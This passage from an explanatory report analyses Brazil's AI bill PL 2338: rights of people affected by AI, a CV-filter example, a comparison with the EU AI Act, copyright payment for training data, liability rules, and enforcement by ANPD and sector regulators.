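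A company that later learns of an unexpected and significant risk to people's rights must immediately report it to the regulators and to the other companies in the supply chain, and notify the people affected where necessary. The bill also requires companies to report serious incidents. Gabrilli proposed that companies under a sector regulator report each incident only once, following that regulator's rules, and Gomes accepted her amendment in part to give sector regulators a larger role.

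Public bodies have extra duties when they use high-risk AI. They must record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. They must also publish their preliminary assessments, so it is unclear how the rule making these assessments optional applies to them.

### Rights

Articles 5 and 6 of the November draft separate the rights that every system triggers from those that only high-risk systems trigger.

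Whatever a system's risk class, people have a right to clear, free information that they are dealing with AI, unless the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence. They also have rights to privacy, protection of their personal data, and freedom from unlawful discrimination, including the correction of discriminatory bias. The bill's definitions cover indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. CGI.br, which steers internet policy in Brazil, considers this part of the bill fundamental because AI systems can have unforeseen effects.

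People affected by a high-risk system can also demand an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time, but it does not have to reveal trade secrets. They can contest the result and request a review, and they have a right to human review that depends on the context, the risk and the state of the art. They can complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as a group.

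In earlier drafts, stronger rights and duties applied to systems with significant legal effects on people. In November, Gomes replaced that criterion with the risk classes, which he thought would give companies more legal certainty. As a result, two people harmed equally by software can have different rights if only one of the systems is on the list.

### A CV filter, step by step

Suppose a software firm in Recife sells a CV filter to a supermarket chain. The chain receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. The filter scores them all, sends the 200 with the highest scores to human resources, and automatically rejects everyone else, including an applicant called Joana.

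The firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Neither has to carry out a preliminary assessment, but the filter is still high-risk because article 14 lists the filtering of candidates without conditions. Senator Izalci Lucas proposed deleting that item, but Gomes kept it. If the chain decides to assess the filter, it can request the information it needs from the firm.

The firm must complete an impact assessment before selling the filter. The assessment should consider, for instance, whether the filter marks down older applicants or people from poor neighbourhoods, and what the firm has done about it. It is less certain whether the chain needs its own assessment. The draft places the duty on the developer or deployer that puts a system on the market, and the chain only uses one. But the draft also ties the duty to high-risk *use* and to each company's role, which suggests the chain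 would have to assess at least its own hiring process.

Once the filter is running, the chain has to check the results for discrimination. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the filter passes 130 of the men (13%) and 70 of the women (7%). The draft sets no threshold for when such a gap becomes unlawful, and indirect discrimination counts only if the rule behind it is abusive or illegal. If the gap arose because the filter penalised career breaks, the chain would struggle to justify that penalty for jobs stacking shelves, and would have to correct the problem. If the problem was unexpected and serious, the chain would also have to tell the regulators and the firm immediately.

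Joana has a right to know that an AI system assessed her application. She can demand an explanation, and might learn that the filter lowered her score for a two-year gap and a lack of supermarket experience. She could reply that she had worked in a supermarket under a different job title, and have a person look at her application again. The firm could probably keep the exact formula secret. The reviewer might also reject her, and nothing in the draft's rights chapter requires the chain to hold a job open during the review. Regulators would set the deadlines later, and her rights might not help her much if a review took a month and the chain filled its vacancies in a week.

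If a bank's scoring system had instead refused Joana a loan, she would have fewer rights under the bill. She could learn that she had dealt with an AI system and complain about discrimination or misuse of her data, but she would have no right to an explanation or human review unless regulators had classified credit scoring as high-risk. The LGPD already lets people request a review of credit decisions made entirely by automated systems, though not necessarily by a person.

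### When the AI only prepares the decision

The November draft excludes from the high-risk class any system that serves as "intermediary technology" and neither influences nor determines the result, as well as any system that performs a narrow procedural task. Many employers would say that their software rejects nobody. The supermarket's filter, for example, might only rank the 2,000 applications and leave every decision to a recruiter.

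A program that converts every CV to the same format would clearly qualify for the exclusion, but one that ranks them almost certainly would not. A recruiter with 2,000 CVs and two days will start at the top and may never reach the bottom, so the order influences the result even if the recruiter is free to ignore it. Gomes's reasoning on a similar question supports this reading. He rejected Senator Mecias de Jesus's proposal to take AI systems in the courts off the high-risk list if humans supervised them, partly because supervisors may trust a system too much to question it.

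Software that writes three lines about each applicant without a score is harder to classify. It arguably only saves reading time, but a summary that leaves out Joana's supermarket job could keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score could. The word "influence" probably makes the summariser high-risk, unless the recruiter also reads the full CVs.

The education item covers student selection only where the AI system is a "determining factor", and the employment item has no such limit. A university that used a ranking as one consideration among several might therefore avoid the high-risk duties that would apply to a supermarket using the same kind of ranking.

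Even where the rule is clear, it may be difficult to prove how much the ranking influenced the recruiter. The best evidence would be records of human supervision, but a company has to keep those only if its system is high-risk. An employer that decides the exclusion applies can therefore stop keeping the records that might prove it wrong. Joana would also be in a weak position, because the right to an explanation depends on the same classification. Regulators could settle the common cases in advance by listing which recruitment tools count as high-risk, as article 16 allows. Until they do, employers will make the initial classification of their own software.

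## What did Brazil take from the EU AI Act, and what did it change?

Brazil took the EU's framework of banned uses, high-risk uses and separate rules for general-purpose AI, but changed many of the rules within it. *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, described the 2023 text as largely inspired by European law. By November 2024, Gomes was presenting his draft as a move away from Europe's "precautionary" approach. He cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised the burden of EU technology rules.

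The table compares the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, with Gomes's November draft, updated with the changes senators made to the bans and high-risk list before the vote.

| Point | EU AI Act | PL 2338 | What Brazil did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Longer list, including social scoring by companies | Shorter list, plus autonomous weapons | Adapted |
| High-risk list | Regulated products and eight fields of use | One list of twelve uses | Adapted |
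| Who classifies | The developer, which must document any exemption it claims | The company, if it chooses to; regulators publish lists | Adapted |
| Checks before sale | Compulsory conformity assessment, supported by technical standards | Compulsory impact assessment; conformity assessment optional | Mostly left out |
| Individual rights | Explanation and complaint | Also contesting, human review and correction of bias | Extended |
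| Supervision | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | ANPD and sector regulators | Adapted |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million or 2% of revenue in Brazil | Adapted and lowered |

### Bans and high-risk uses

The Brazilian bill's bans on manipulating people and on exploiting their vulnerabilities closely follow the EU's. Some differences between the two texts probably arose because Brazilian legislators worked from an early version of the European one. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The EU later extended the ban to private companies, but the Senate text keeps the narrower rule.

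The same history may explain why PL 2338 treats predicting crime from personal profiles as both prohibited and high-risk. The EU's 2021 proposal listed such systems as high-risk. The final Act bans them if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits, and classes them as high-risk if they also use other evidence. The Senate text omits the word "solely", which separates the two categories in the EU Act.

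The Senate left out three of the EU's bans: scraping faces from the internet to build databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to deduce traits such as race or sexual orientation. Brazil classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead. The European Parliament proposed these bans in June 2023, a month after Pacheco introduced his bill, but senators had another eighteen months to add them. Two more EU bans took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers nudification apps, and Brazil has no equivalent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Senate text bans such systems only if they were built for that purpose.

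The EU AI Act and Brazil's bill both ban live facial recognition in public places with exceptions for the police, but Brazil's exceptions are wider. In the EU, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, respond to a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed crimes that carry at least four years in prison. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours in urgent cases. Brazil's exceptions also cover catching people in the act and carrying out any arrest warrant, mostly without a judge's prior approval. Brazilian police already use facial recognition cameras, which probably made a stricter rule harder to pass.

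The ban on autonomous weapons is Brazil's own addition. The EU Act excludes military systems from its scope altogether.

The EU treats AI in many regulated products as high-risk, in addition to the uses on its list. Brazil's bill has no such general rule and instead names medical uses and autonomous vehicles in its single list. It also leaves out three uses on the EU's list: credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and systems meant to influence how people vote. Senators may have seen no need for the last of these because the Superior Electoral Court has its own rules. Removing credit scoring suited the banks, and BNamericas reported in *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* that the banking federation Febraban supported the final text.

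Brazil copied the EU's exemption for listed systems that do not really influence a decision, but left out a limit. In the EU, a listed system cannot use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it processes their personal data automatically to evaluate them. A program that ranks job applicants does this, so a European employer cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the program only assists the recruiter, as a Brazilian employer might.

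### Classification and checks before sale

In the EU, developers classify their own systems. If a system is on the high-risk list but its developer thinks it is exempt, the developer must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. The Commission can add uses to the list or remove them. Brazil's bill requires a preliminary assessment only from developers of general-purpose and generative AI. Gomes wanted regulators to do much less before a system reaches the market and more afterward.

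The EU also requires a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed uses, the developer does the assessment itself, then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside checks before the AI Act.

Technical standards make these checks workable. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not say what is appropriate for a CV filter. European standards bodies are writing standards that turn such words into procedures and tests. The law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the duties that standard covers.

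Brazil left out most of the EU's system for checking and certifying AI products. Under article 34 of the November draft, regulators may accredit organisations to check systems, and may agree to recognise assessments from other countries. A Brazilian regulator could accept a European certificate, but the draft does not require a company to obtain one. The EU's CE mark lets a product cross 27 countries without 27 separate checks, which Brazil, as a single country, does not need. Brazil's legislators may also have doubted that regulators could build such a system quickly.

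The Brazilian bill would rely on algorithmic impact assessments. The EU requires a similar study of effects on fundamental rights only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Brazil would require an assessment for every high-risk system and publish its conclusions, apart from trade secrets. The jurists probably took this idea from data protection law, where such studies were already common.

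### Rights, supervision and fines

The EU AI Act gives individuals few rights. Anyone can complain to an authority, and people seriously affected by a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system can demand an explanation from the deployer. The rights to contest a decision and to have a person review it come from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which mostly limits them to fully automated decisions.

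Brazil's AI bill includes all these rights and applies them to recommendations and predictions as well as decisions. Brazil had more reason than the EU to include them, because its data protection law (LGPD) does not guarantee that a human will carry out the review. The bill's protection from discrimination adds less, since Brazilian and European anti-discrimination laws already provide much of it.

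Supervision differs mainly because the EU is a union of states. Each member state appoints its own authorities, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Brazil's bill would make the ANPD the single national coordinator and leave each sector to its existing regulator.

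For a banned use, the EU can fine a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines for breaching most other duties go up to €15 million or 3%. The November draft sets a limit of R$50 million per infringement (about €8 million) "or" up to 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, but its garbled wording leaves unclear whether the percentage can exceed R$50 million. A company with €50 billion in worldwide turnover, including R$6 billion in Brazil, could be fined up to €3.5 billion in the EU. In Brazil, its largest fine would be R$120 million (about €20 million) if the percentage can exceed the limit, and R$50 million if it cannot.

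The Brazilian penalties are harsher in one respect. A company that develops, supplies or uses a prohibited system must at least pay a fine and suspend some or all of its activities, while the EU Act leaves the choice of penalty more open.

### Payment for training data

The bill's largest departure from EU law concerns the books, songs, photographs and news articles that companies use to train AI models. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. Research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their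 training content. Neither law requires developers to pay, so owners earn money only if they opt out and then sell a licence.

Gandelman (2026), in *Indicação 76/2026*, reproduces the copyright chapter of the Senate text. Silvia Gandelman chairs the copyright commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers. The chapter has four main rules:

- Developers must publish a summary of the protected works they used, subject to trade secrets.
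- Research bodies, schools, museums, public archives and libraries may mine works without permission for non-commercial purposes, unless they have ties to a company that supplies AI systems.
- In all other cases, owners can forbid the use of their works.
- Anyone who uses protected works to develop AI must pay the owners.

Brazil's bill would require a company that trains a music generator on a singer's songs to pay her, even if she had never objected to AI training. Under EU law, the company would normally owe her nothing in that case. The bill would also let her forbid the use, and the company could still be liable for damages if she did so only after the training.

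The bill does not set a price. Owners can negotiate individually or through the collecting societies that already license music, and may let companies use their work for free. Payment must be reasonable and proportionate, and must take into account the company's size and how much the AI's output competes with the original works. Even a large sum could mean little for each owner. For example, R$100 million divided equally among 50 million works would be R$2 per work.

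The copyright chapter became more favourable to copyright owners in the last days before the vote. Gomes's November draft had included journalism organisations in the research exemption, required payment only if a company offered its system commercially, and let start-ups pay later. None of these provisions is in the text Gandelman reproduces. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* describes a meeting at which artists, led by the producer Paula Lavigne, pressed Pacheco and the government's leader in Congress to protect copyright. The chapter also left out an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that was close to the EU's rule, under which developers would need permission only if owners had expressly reserved their rights. Another omitted amendment, published by the Senado Federal, would have let owners easily refuse the use of their material,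 work by work and by automated means. Without it, the bill gives owners a right to refuse but no standard way for a developer's software to detect the refusal.

Artists argue that AI companies build their products from human work and then compete with the people who did it. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) quotes a supporter of the bill as saying that many digital artists were already losing their jobs. In April 2024, the recording industry's association and other creative groups sent senators a letter, published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), that asked for protection and cited the newly approved EU Act. The bill gives artists a stronger right than the EU does.

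News publishers have a similar and arguably more urgent complaint, because a chatbot's summary of this morning's reporting may replace a visit to the newspaper's site. On 3 August 2026, Congress's Social Communication Council, an advisory body, debated whether AI companies should pay journalists and other content producers, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that experts and government representatives at the debate favoured protecting journalism without blocking innovation.

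In December 2024 the software association ABES and 13 other groups, including associations of start-ups and data centres, argued in an open letter that the duties to pay and to disclose datasets could make AI training unfeasible in Brazil, especially for commercial use, BNamericas reported.

The strength of this argument depends on where the duty applies, and the copyright chapter does not mention models trained abroad. If only training inside Brazil triggers payment, the associations' argument is strong, because companies could train in Texas and sell in São Paulo, and the singer in Recife would get nothing. If everyone who sells a model in Brazil has to pay, moving the training gains them nothing, though some might keep their products out of the country. EU legislators addressed this problem in the AI Act's preamble by writing that the copyright policy should apply wherever the training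 takes place. Brazil's legislators would need a similarly clear rule for the payment duty to work.

Foreigners who live abroad get paid for the use of their works in AI training only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. Since the EU has no such payment, a French novelist living in France would probably receive nothing, whereas a Brazilian one would be paid. This keeps money from flowing mainly to American and European publishers, but it makes Brazilian works more expensive to train on than most foreign ones, so developers might use fewer of them. The rule may also conflict with the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own.

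Gandelman wrote on 8 July 2026 that deputies in the Chamber were discussing whether to delete all or part of the copyright chapter, and warned that this could endanger rights guaranteed by the Constitution and treaties such as the Berne Convention. The Culture Ministry's copyright secretary had defended the chapter before the Chamber's committee in September 2025, arguing that unclear rules raise the risk of lawsuits for AI companies too. The secretary's slides, which the Chamber published, also listed possible additions, including a tax credit for AI companies on the protected content they use. The credit would shift part of the cost to taxpayers, but it might make a deal easier.

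Deleting the chapter would leave courts to decide whether training is legal, because Brazil's 1998 copyright law has no general exception for text and data mining. The Senate, which has the final say, could also restore the chapter.

### Who pays for the damage?

The second major departure was a set of liability rules in the 2023 text, which the Senate mostly removed. Article 27 made the developers and deployers of high-risk systems liable without fault, so they would have to pay for damage even if they had been careful, each in proportion to its part in the harm. For all other systems, the law would presume that the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. A company could escape liability if, for example, the victim or a third party had caused the damage alone.

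The EU AI Act has no liability rule like the one in the Brazilian text, which resembles the European Parliament's 2020 recommendation that operators of high-risk AI be liable without fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker directive that would have kept the need to prove fault but made evidence easier to obtain, and it gave up on that directive in 2025. The main EU measure left is a new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, destroyed property and lost data, and not normally for an unfair job rejection.

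Consumer groups in Brazil had pressed the jurists on this subject. Idec, which had campaigned for the Consumer Protection Code of 1990, singled out liability in its submission to them. Gomes replaced the special regime with a reference to existing law, and articles 35 to 39 of the November draft explain how it would work:

- If the victim is a consumer, the Consumer Protection Code applies. It already makes suppliers liable without fault for most defective products and services.
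- In other cases the Civil Code applies, and the judge chooses the type of liability by considering how autonomous and how risky the system is, and who the parties are.
- The judge must shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in too weak a position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

The Civil Code normally requires fault, but article 927 makes an exception for activities that by their nature put other people's rights at risk. A judge could therefore still hold the deployer of a high-risk system liable without fault, and the bill's reference to risk would support that reading.

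The change would affect Joana, the job applicant in the CV filter example, because she was not a consumer when she applied to work at the supermarket. Under the 2023 text she would have had to prove that the filter harmed her, but not that anybody was careless. Under the November draft she would need to persuade a judge either that the supermarket or the software firm was at fault or that filtering CVs is a risky activity. The judge would probably put the burden of proof on the companies, since she cannot inspect the software. If a bank's software had wrongly refused her a loan, she would be a consumer and the easier rule would apply. The change matters most for workers, job applicants and other people who are not customers of the company that harmed them.

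Gomes's approach keeps the law simple, and it may also make regulators more willing to add technologies to the high-risk list. Under the 2023 text, each addition would have exposed all users of that technology to liability without fault. But under Gomes's approach, two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same CV filter, and neither the victim nor the company would know in advance which rule applied.

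### Europe postpones its own rules

While the Chamber was considering the bill, the EU delayed the part of its law that Brazil had copied most closely. Duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 in a package known as the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). The European Parliament adopted an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

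The final regulation is dated 8 July and was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a delay of twelve months.

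The EU postponed these duties because companies did not yet have enough technical standards and guidelines to follow, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some other changes, such as the narrower definition of a safety component, eased the rules, but the new bans added to them. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* notes that the amended law keeps its risk-based approach.

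The delay weakens the practical argument that Brazil should follow the EU because companies selling in Europe will already have done most of the work. Those companies now have little legal reason to finish it before December 2027. A Brazilian law with short deadlines could make them comply in Brazil first, without European standards to guide them. But if Congress passed the bill in 2027 and gave companies at least a year to prepare, the Brazilian duties would probably start after the European ones.

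The delay shows how hard it is to apply general duties before anyone has written the details, but it is weaker evidence on whether the risk classes are a good idea. PL 2338 also leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including the form of impact assessments and the deadlines for explanations. Brazilian legislators could avoid a similar postponement by making each duty start only after regulators have published the rules for it.

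One of the EU's amendments, which could also be useful to Brazil, gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick. The November draft requires deployers to check for discrimination but does not expressly allow them to use sensitive data, such as applicants' race, to do so.

### Is the Brazilian text stricter?

ABES called the Senate text "even more prescriptive and restrictive" than the EU's, BNamericas reported in December 2024. ABES is right about copyright, because the bill would make developers pay copyright owners who have not objected to the use of their work, and no EU law does. The bill also goes further than the EU Act on impact assessments, on the rights of people affected by AI and on suspending companies that break the bans.

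The claim is much weaker for ordinary high-risk systems. If the software firm in Recife sold its CV filter in Europe, it would need a risk management system, a quality management system, detailed technical documentation, automatic logs, a conformity assessment, the CE mark and an entry in the database. In Brazil it would need an impact assessment, safety tests and records of its governance, all subject to "reasonable efforts" and to any waiver that sector regulators allowed. Europe also has more bans, tighter limits on the police and much larger fines. Regulators could narrow the gap later, but the bill as written is probably less strict for most companies that do not train their own models.

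The word "prescriptive" also fits the EU Act better than it fits the November draft. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, one of which sets out the contents of the technical documentation. The draft puts most of the high-risk duties into a single article.

ABES also complained that the bill regulates the technology rather than its use. However, the bill classifies high-risk systems by purpose and mostly exempts research before sale. Its rules on the technology itself mainly cover general-purpose AI, generative AI and training data, and the EU also regulates general-purpose models directly. ABES proposed limiting the law to prohibited uses, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That would make it narrower than the EU Act, which also sets transparency duties for ordinary chatbots and deepfakes.

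## Who would enforce the law, and what rules apply already?

PL 2338 would leave enforcement to the data protection authority, ANPD, and the existing sector regulators, working together in a national system called the SIA. ANPD already applies the data protection law, the LGPD, to AI, and in 2024 used it to stop Meta for two months from training AI on Brazilians' posts.

### How the SIA would work

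The rules below come from the draft that Gomes filed on 3 December 2024. The Senado Federal log shows one more accepted amendment and a wording change in article 44 before the final vote.

The SIA would consist of ANPD, the sector regulators, a council for regulatory cooperation, and a committee of scientists and other experts. The council and the committee would mostly advise. The president would decide by decree which regulators join. In proposals to the Senate committee, ANPD (2024) gave the telecoms regulator Anatel and the central bank as examples, and proposed itself as the best body to coordinate them.

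ANPD would write the general rules, and each sector regulator would apply them in its own market and add specific ones.

| Matter | ANPD | Sector regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Sets the procedure and the required contents | Receives and analyses them |
| High-risk list | Publishes the combined list | Decides which uses in its market belong on it |
| Serious incidents | Sets the reporting procedure | Sets deadlines, receives the reports and can order a remedy |
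| Audits | Can audit high-risk systems or order an audit | Supervises companies' safeguards in its market |
| Markets without a regulator | Does both jobs | None |

The last row could matter most. Hospitals, banks and phone companies all have regulators, but hiring does not, so ANPD would probably supervise the supermarket's CV filter, and Joana would take her complaint there. Two senators, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, tried to delete this residual role because they thought it gave one authority too much power. Gomes kept it so that markets without their own regulator would be covered.

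The role covers only economic activities, though, which excludes policing. ANPD could ask a police force for details of its facial recognition system and issue a technical opinion, but the draft does not clearly make any regulator responsible for the police.

The amendment that Gomes accepted at the last moment limits the regulators further. Under it, only a separate law could regulate the circulation of online content in ways that could affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend posts. Regulators therefore probably could not put social media recommendation systems back on the high-risk list themselves.

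### When regulators disagree

If the central bank decided that credit scoring was not high-risk and ANPD, after complaints of bias, disagreed, Article 16 would favour the central bank, because it lets sector regulators prevail on the "technical and specific aspects" of AI in their markets. But ANPD can issue general guidance on how AI affects fundamental rights, and sector rules have to respect ANPD's general rules. ANPD could argue that discrimination against borrowers is a question of rights, not a technical aspect of banking.

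The draft names no one to settle the dispute. The two could sign a regulatory agreement dividing the work, or go to the federal government's mediation chamber, whose role the executive would define later. If neither worked, the dispute would probably end up in court. The central bank would be in the stronger position throughout, because a 2021 law made it autonomous and no minister can give it orders.

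Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy group, argues that this design creates conflicts between regulators' powers and could produce contradictory rules. It wants the law to give ANPD an explicit duty to keep the rules consistent. That would help companies that answer to several regulators, such as a bank that also sells insurance. But it would also let a young authority overrule older ones that know their markets better, and those regulators and the industries they supervise have little reason to accept that.

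### Fines and other penalties

The R$50 million limit applies to each infringement, so a company that broke three rules could face three fines. The draft does not define an infringement, so it is unclear whether a company whose biased filter rejects 1,800 people has broken the law once or 1,800 times.

The "or" between R$50 million and 2% of revenue in the AI bill is a bigger problem. The LGPD's equivalent clause clearly limits a fine to 2% of revenue, and never more than R$50 million per infringement. If the "or" is a drafting mistake, the AI bill works the same way. If it is deliberate, the two figures are alternatives, and any violator could face the higher one.

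| Annual revenue in Brazil | 2% of revenue | Maximum if R$50 million is a ceiling | Maximum if the higher figure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R$4 million | R$80,000 | R$80,000 | R$50 million |
| R$10 billion | R$200 million | R$50 million | R$200 million |

The choice of reading matters far more to the small company, whose maximum fine is 625 times higher on the second reading. In Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a lawyer called the R$50 million fine a death sentence for a start-up, since Brazilian AI firms at an early funding stage typically raised between R$10 million and R$50 million in 2024. That is true only on the second reading, and even then regulators would have to consider the company's finances, its good faith and the seriousness of the harm, so a fine of that size for a small firm seems very unlikely. Investors may still worry about it, and the Chamber could remove that worry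 by copying the LGPD's wording.

Regulators could also issue a warning, publicise the infringement, suspend the system, forbid the company to process certain databases or bar it from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years. For a company whose only product is an AI system, a suspension could do more harm than any fine. Public bodies would be exempt from fines but not from the other penalties. The same conduct could also bring penalties under the LGPD or consumer law, although regulators would have to take earlier penalties into account.

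### Sandboxes and starting dates

The draft requires ANPD and the sector regulators to promote regulatory sandboxes, and lets them suspend their own rules for companies that test a system there for a limited period. For example, the health regulator might waive some of its paperwork for a start-up testing software that detects tumours. It could not waive anyone else's rules, and the start-up would still have to pay for any harm to patients. Small firms, start-ups and scientific institutions would have priority. A sector regulator running a sandbox would have to inform ANPD, which could comment but not veto.

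The law would take effect in stages:

- **On publication:** the SIA and the regulators' powers, except the penalties; the incentives for innovation and small firms; and the duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training material.
- **After 180 days:** the bans, the rules for general-purpose and generative AI, and the rest of the copyright chapter, including payment.
- **After 730 days:** everything else, including the high-risk duties, people's rights and the penalties.

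If the president signed the law and published it on 1 March 2027, the bans would start in late August 2027 and the penalties around the end of February 2029. For the eighteen months in between, it would be illegal to sell a social scoring system to a city government, but regulators could not fine the seller under the AI law. A court could still order the seller to stop. The drafters presumably wanted to give regulators time to write their rules on penalties, which need a public consultation first, but they could have let the penalties for banned uses start earlier. The EU had a similar but shorter gap, with its bans applying six months before its fines.

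### The constitutional objection

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies. The Supreme Court has applied the same principle to laws that give federal bodies new duties. A senator proposed PL 2338, which would make ANPD the coordinator of a new system and the regulator of every market that does not already have one. The president's signature would not fix this defect, because the Court has held that signing a bill does not make up for the lack of a presidential proposal.

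When Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, the bill also created ANPD, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part, citing this rule. He then created the authority himself by provisional measure that December. If the Court struck down the enforcement chapter of an AI law, the bans and rights might survive, but there would be no coordinator to enforce them and no regulator for areas such as hiring.

Lula's government sent Congress its own bill on 8 December 2025, numbered 6237/2025 according to MLex's *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*. The full text appears in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, a submission to the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers by Marques Junior (2025). In the memo accompanying the bill, the ministers wrote that the executive should propose how to organise itself for the work PL 2338 would bring. They did not mention the constitutional problem, but a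 presidential bill is the usual way to solve it.

The government's version differs from the Senate's in several ways:

- A Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD, would sit at the top of the SIA. It would set policy for the regulators to carry out and could require them to consider changes to the high-risk list.
- ANPD's residual role would cover "economic and social" activities, which might bring in the police.
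- The cooperation council would become an advisory committee of business and civil society. Gomes had refused to give business confederations seats in the SIA, on the grounds that it should coordinate public bodies.
- Regulators would use seven criteria to add high-risk uses instead of eleven. The government's list leaves out threats to information, free expression and democracy, which senators on the right had tried to delete and Gomes had kept.
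- Sector regulators could require a qualified professional to take responsibility for a high-risk system before a company sells or uses it.

The ministerial council could settle disputes among the SIA's regulators by issuing guidelines on how their powers fit together. It would also expose the system to political influence. The head of ANPD would hold one of up to six seats, and the other members would be ministers whom the president can dismiss. A government that wanted to protect a police project or hurt an unfriendly company would have a formal way to press for changes to the high-risk list, though the regulators would still make the decision.

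The government's bill directs ANPD to write rules for the impact assessments and incident reports required "in this law", but only PL 2338 requires them. Congress therefore has to merge the two bills or pass them together with matching cross-references. Merging them would also strengthen the constitutional case, since the president would have proposed the provisions that only a president may propose.

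### Is ANPD ready?

ANPD started work in 2020 as part of the president's office and became a separate public body in 2022. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency, like the ones for telecoms and health, and changed *Autoridade* in its name to *Agência*. The measure also created 200 posts for data protection specialists. Until then, ANPD had no career staff and relied mostly on civil servants on loan from other bodies.

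Two hundred specialists would be a small staff for enforcing the LGPD, a new law on children's safety online and the AI law, including in every market without a regulator. The Senate text gives the executive two years to provide the resources ANPD needs but sets no amount. The ministers' memo describes ANPD's new duties in some detail but gives no figure for staff or money.

ANPD's record of fines is also modest. Its first, in 2023, was R$14,400 against a very small telemarketing company. The agency has had more effect by ordering companies to stop a practice, as it did with Meta.

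### The rules that already apply

Brazil has no general AI law, but companies that use AI already have to follow several other laws. In the JOTA article *A IA brasileira não começa do zero, mas precisa de direção*, da Hora (2026) argued that the next government's task is to make the existing pieces work together, not to invent an AI policy.

**The LGPD** applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, in training or in use. A company needs a legal ground listed in the law, such as consent, and must tell people what it does with their data. People can request a review of fully automated decisions and ask for the criteria behind them. If the company withholds the criteria as trade secrets, ANPD can audit the system for discrimination. Joana could use these rights against the supermarket today if the filter rejected her without human involvement.

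**Consumer law** imposes liability without fault, and it applies to chatbots as it does to other products. It also fills some gaps in the AI bill. The Superior Court of Justice has held that banks may use credit scores without customers' consent, but that customers can ask which personal information the score used and where it came from. A customer whom a bank refuses a loan therefore has a right to a partial explanation, even though the Senate took credit scoring off the high-risk list.

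Electoral rules are the strictest that already apply. In 2024 the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigns, required campaigns to label other AI-generated content and banned chatbots that pretend to be a candidate. Candidates who use deepfakes can lose their registration or, if elected, their office. The court kept these rules for the 2026 election and tightened them around voting day. They don't cover deepfakes unrelated to elections.

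**The online child protection law**, known as the ECA Digital, dates from September 2025 and took effect in March 2026. It covers apps, games and other online services that children are likely to use, including AI chatbots. Companies must design these services to reduce risks to children, check users' ages where content is unsuitable for minors, and remove material that sexually exploits minors. ANPD also enforces this law, and fines can reach 10% of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement.

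### ANPD against Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its privacy policy on 26 June 2024 so it could train generative AI on its users' public posts, photos and captions. On 2 July ANPD ordered it to suspend the new policy in Brazil and stop using the data, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of noncompliance. The order was a preventive measure, which ANPD can issue before it finishes an investigation if waiting could cause serious damage.

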